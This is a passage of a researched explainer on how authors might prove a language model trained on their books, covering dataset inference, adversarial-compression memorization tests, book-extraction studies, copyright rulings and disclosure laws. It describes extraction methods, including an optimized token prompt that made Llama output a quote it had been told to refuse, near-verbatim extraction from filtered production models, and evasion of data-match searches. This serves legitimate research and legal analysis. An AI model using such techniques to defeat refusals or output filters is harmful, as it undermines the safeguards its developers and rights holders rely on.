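All the language-model tests above need the model's loss or token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, use paid fine-tuning services, through which some companies let customers train a model further on their own data. They fine-tune the model on part of the suspect collection and measure how much its continuations of the rest change. The change tends to be larger if the original developer had already trained on the collection. To judge whether the change is unusually large, they repeat the process with text that the developer can't have used.

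On a small Pythia model, this identified 15 of the 22 parts of the Pile with no false positives. They also tried it on GPT-3.5, at an estimated cost of $156 per collection. The p-value was 0.00006 for books OpenAI is thought to have used and 0.71 for books it is thought not to have used. However, the second group's books are newer, so this comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA. The method can help with published works, but only if the company sells fine-tuning and the author has suitable unseen text.

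Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, need neither the loss nor a held-out set. They take five open models that never trained on the collection, fine-tune a copy of each on it, and check whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the originals or the copies. The method was right every time when the innocent models had trained on unrelated data. When they had trained on the other half of the same dataset, it wrongly flagged 2 of 20 for one dataset and 3 of 20 for another. The datasets were collections of questions and answers that developers use for fine-tuning, often with several passes over the data. The method may work for the owner of such a dataset, but the results provide little evidence about whether it would work for a novel used only once in pre-training.

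A developer can also weaken tests of this kind by rewriting text before training on it. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases, and single-text tests then did much worse at recognizing the originals. They did not try dataset inference, which might still detect some signal, since the single-text tests kept an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 when they updated all of the model's weights. A developer may rewrite its data simply to train a better model, which is the aim of Maini's work on rephrasing.

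## Reproduced text, developers' records and disclosure

If a model outputs a page of a novel word for word, that page is more direct evidence than any of these statistics. Like the *Times* exhibit, it supports claim 3, that the model can reproduce the text, and usually claim 1 as well. The dispute is then over how much the prompt helped, since a chatbot can also repeat a paragraph that a user pastes in.

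### A prompt shorter than the text

Maini and four colleagues at CMU proposed a rule for this. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text from the training data as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it exactly. They measure this with a ratio:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

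They treat anything above 1 as memorized, though they leave courts free to choose a stricter threshold.

In one example, they asked Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model, for a famous quote and searched for extra tokens that would make it produce a particular saying, which begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". Two tokens, "Iron" and "imper", were enough. The saying is about 24 tokens long, so the ratio of its length to the number of added tokens is about 12. If the six or so tokens of the request were also counted, the ratio would be about 3.

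The search for a short prompt starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target text more likely. If the model produces the text, the search is repeated with one token fewer, and if it doesn't, with five more. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so it may understate the ratio, which would favour the developer.

A ratio above 1 is not mathematical proof that the model stored the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt token can carry up to 15.6 bits of information, while ordinary prose might carry about 4 bits per token for a good model. In principle, 26 well-chosen tokens could therefore single out a 100-token passage that the model had never trained on. The evidence for the rule comes from experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings, or for Associated Press sentences published after the models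 had finished training. With a small Pythia model, they found one for almost half of the famous quotes they tested.

They thought the rule suited legal use partly because a judge can follow a count of tokens more easily than a measure based on probabilities. The rule is also harder to evade than the usual test, which gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it completes the rest. When they instructed the Llama model not to give famous quotes, it refused a plain request for one, but a few odd tokens still made it produce the quote. They also trained a model on facts about invented authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of the answers about those facts exactly, but a considerable share of the answers remained compressible.

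The paper also contains one of Maini's clearest statements about copyright. Under the heading "Membership is not memorization", he and his co-authors wrote that "it is okay to read copyrighted books, but copying is problematic", and compared a comedian who learns from recordings with one who steals jokes. On this view, claim 3 matters much more than claims 1 and 2. Two months later, in the paper on dataset inference, Maini and a different group of co-authors treated unlicensed training as a possible harm to creators in itself. Both positions are defensible, but quoting only one as Maini's settled view would be misleading.

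### The legal account of memorization

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whose essay Maini assigned to his students, define memorization differently. They say a model has memorized a work if someone can, by any means and with a prompt of any length, reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work from the model.

The two definitions can give different results. A model that reproduces a whole chapter with one comma out of place fails the compression test, which requires an exact match, but clearly meets the legal definition. A one-line saying that passes the compression test may be too short for copyright protection. Under both definitions, filtering a model's output doesn't remove what it has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann go further and argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, even if no one extracts the text.

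Lawyers still disagree about that last step. In an interview for The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented Meta and Stability AI, wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a book or only holds instructions for making a copy on request. The technical definition of memorization is also unsettled, and Maini and colleagues listed a robust one as future work in their December 2025 tutorial.

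### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens at each step. They then multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50 tokens to get the probability that it would reproduce that passage exactly. Even if a model gives every correct token a 90% probability, the product is only about 0.5%, so a high probability for the whole passage is very unlikely without memorization.

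The table shows how much of two books was in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both books.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
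| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

These figures come from short passages, each prompted with the correct preceding text. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. As a check, they ran the passage test on a novel published after Llama's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to their 0.1% threshold.

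A model's failure to reproduce a book doesn't show that its developer didn't train on it. Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff against the company, yet Llama reproduces almost none of the book. Pythia was trained on *Harry Potter* and can't reproduce it either. Averages are also unreliable evidence about a single book, since Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled across Books3 but essentially all of *1984*. An expert therefore has to test the model in dispute on the book in dispute. Carlini gives lawyers similar advice about his own work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

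Closed models can also memorize long passages, and filters evidently don't catch all of them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which also used *Harry Potter* as a test, reports near-verbatim runs of up to 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 821 from GPT-4.1.

### Completing text that was not in the data

A model can also complete text that its developer removed from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token sequences that it could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, and the new model still completed about 40% of them.

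Near-duplicates and shorter fragments that survived the deletion explain most of this, along with some sequences that were simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up on a small OLMo 2 model, and many of the texts that the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

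The finding is therefore less helpful to a developer than it first appears. If a model recites three pages of a novel but wasn't trained on the book, it was most likely trained on other copies of those pages, in which case the developer still used the author's words. The output can't show where the words came from. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, whose developer had not used whole copyrighted books, could reproduce parts of one. Those parts were quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which appear all over the web.

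Liu and colleagues also showed how someone could deliberately evade a search for matching text. They built fine-tuning data that shared no long run of words with a target text but still taught the model to complete it. A developer that tells a court it found no match in its data should have to say what it counted as a match.

### Is the model itself a copy?

Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues point out that such an order could cover a model. Two European courts considered the question a week apart in November 2025.

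In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial, because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held on 4 November that it was not, since the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal.

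The Munich Regional Court ruled the other way on 11 November, in a case that GEMA, the German music-rights society, brought against OpenAI. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and the court thought the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction under German law. The ruling was open to appeal.

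The difference is partly due to the evidence. GEMA could show that the model output its lyrics, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. A claimant who wants a court to treat the model as a copy will probably need proof of claim 3 for the specific work, as GEMA had.

In the United States, training a model may be fair use even if the model retains copies of the training text. The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* argued that the company's models retained compressed copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument and still found the training to be fair use. Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, calls the description of training as compression "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". The experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues give some support to Sag's view, because most ordinary text did not compress.

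### Proof from the developer's own files

The writers who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* didn't need a statistical test to show that it had their books, because its own records and emails showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from Books3 and two other pirate libraries. It had also bought and scanned printed books. Alsup found that the training was fair use but the pirated library was not.

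Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 article in The Rio Times. The payments depend on which files Anthropic downloaded, so an author on the list doesn't have to prove that any model was trained on her book, let alone that it can reproduce the text. None of the four claims covers the wrongful acquisition of a copy.

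*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same court two days after *Bartz*, also ended in a finding of fair use, although Mass Law Blog describes the two judges' views of the doctrine as dramatically different. Whether Meta had used the books was not the main dispute there either. Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA had named Books3 as a source, and the authors suing Meta cited that paper in their complaint.

Plaintiffs without such records can fail early. In *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma*, Morgante (2025) reported that a federal judge had dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim in August 2025, and used the case to ask how anyone can prove use of a secret dataset. According to Leshchenko (2026), in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation*, plaintiffs have since focused on where a dataset came from and what records exist of how the developer assembled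 it.

In the *New York Times* suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their results, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. The case is now part of a combined proceeding in New York with suits by authors and other publishers. Sag notes that in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein denied an OpenAI motion to dismiss claims by the authors. The Authors Alliance reported in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the proceeding was still pending in November 2026.

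### What Maini has asked for

Like dataset inference, the compression test needs material that developers control. Schwarzschild and colleagues' version requires the model's weights, so they left out the leading closed models. They are also sceptical about proving membership before an arbiter, because this assumes that a company will be honest about its data.

Maini's only request to developers is that they give the arbiter access to the loss, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024. They did not ask developers to publish their sources. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) calls for the private companies that test models, and may also sell training data to the developers they rank, to disclose their methods. It also suggests a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which these companies would declare their conflicts of interest.

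A law that compelled access to a model's loss could presumably also compel a search of its training data. For most authors the search would be better, because it needs no held-out set and can find a single book. The loss test would still be useful if the developer had deleted its data or the arbiter suspected that the records were incomplete.

### Guessing the data from the model's behaviour

Maini has also tried to work out what OpenAI trains on by studying its models. He wrote about this in a 2025 post and discussed it in a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes the post as a benchmark of the rise of "reasoning data" in OpenAI's models between June 2023 and August 2025. Reasoning data is text in which a problem is worked through step by step.

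A model's behaviour can suggest that its developer has started using more of a certain kind of data, particularly if successive models change abruptly, but it is weak evidence of how the developer produced that behaviour. A model may write out its reasoning because it trained on such text or because its developer later rewarded it for solving problems. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through such rewards, "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Even solid evidence that a developer used a certain kind of data does not show whether a particular novel was included.

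The same caution applies to evidence from a model's weights. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* used the internal numbers for each token in an open OpenAI model to argue that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. A commenter replied that many things affect the size of those numbers and asked for experiments to separate their effects.

### What the disclosure laws would tell an author

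The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed data and users' data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

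California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 2022. Developers must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether any material is copyrighted, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it.

Neither law gives the novelist a list of books. From the EU summary, she might learn that a developer scraped a site that hosts her work, or that it used Books3, where she could then look for her title. Her own website would probably be too small to appear. Under California's law, developers of almost all large models will disclose that their training data includes copyrighted material, which she could already have assumed. A newspaper with a big website would learn more from the EU summary, which may well list its domain but won't identify the articles used.

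Developers resist more detailed disclosure for the commercial and legal reasons described earlier, and both have some merit. The EU law directs officials to take trade secrets into account, and Meta's openness about Books3 helped the authors who sued it. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) counts more than forty pending lawsuits. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for sharing less, and argues that this secrecy harms accountability and innovation.

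Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish the full dataset, but a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential search for a named book. A developer could answer that request without revealing its other sources or how it mixed them. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because a truthful "yes" provides the evidence a plaintiff needs. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises the most open companies, and few are likely to answer such requests unless the law requires all of them to.
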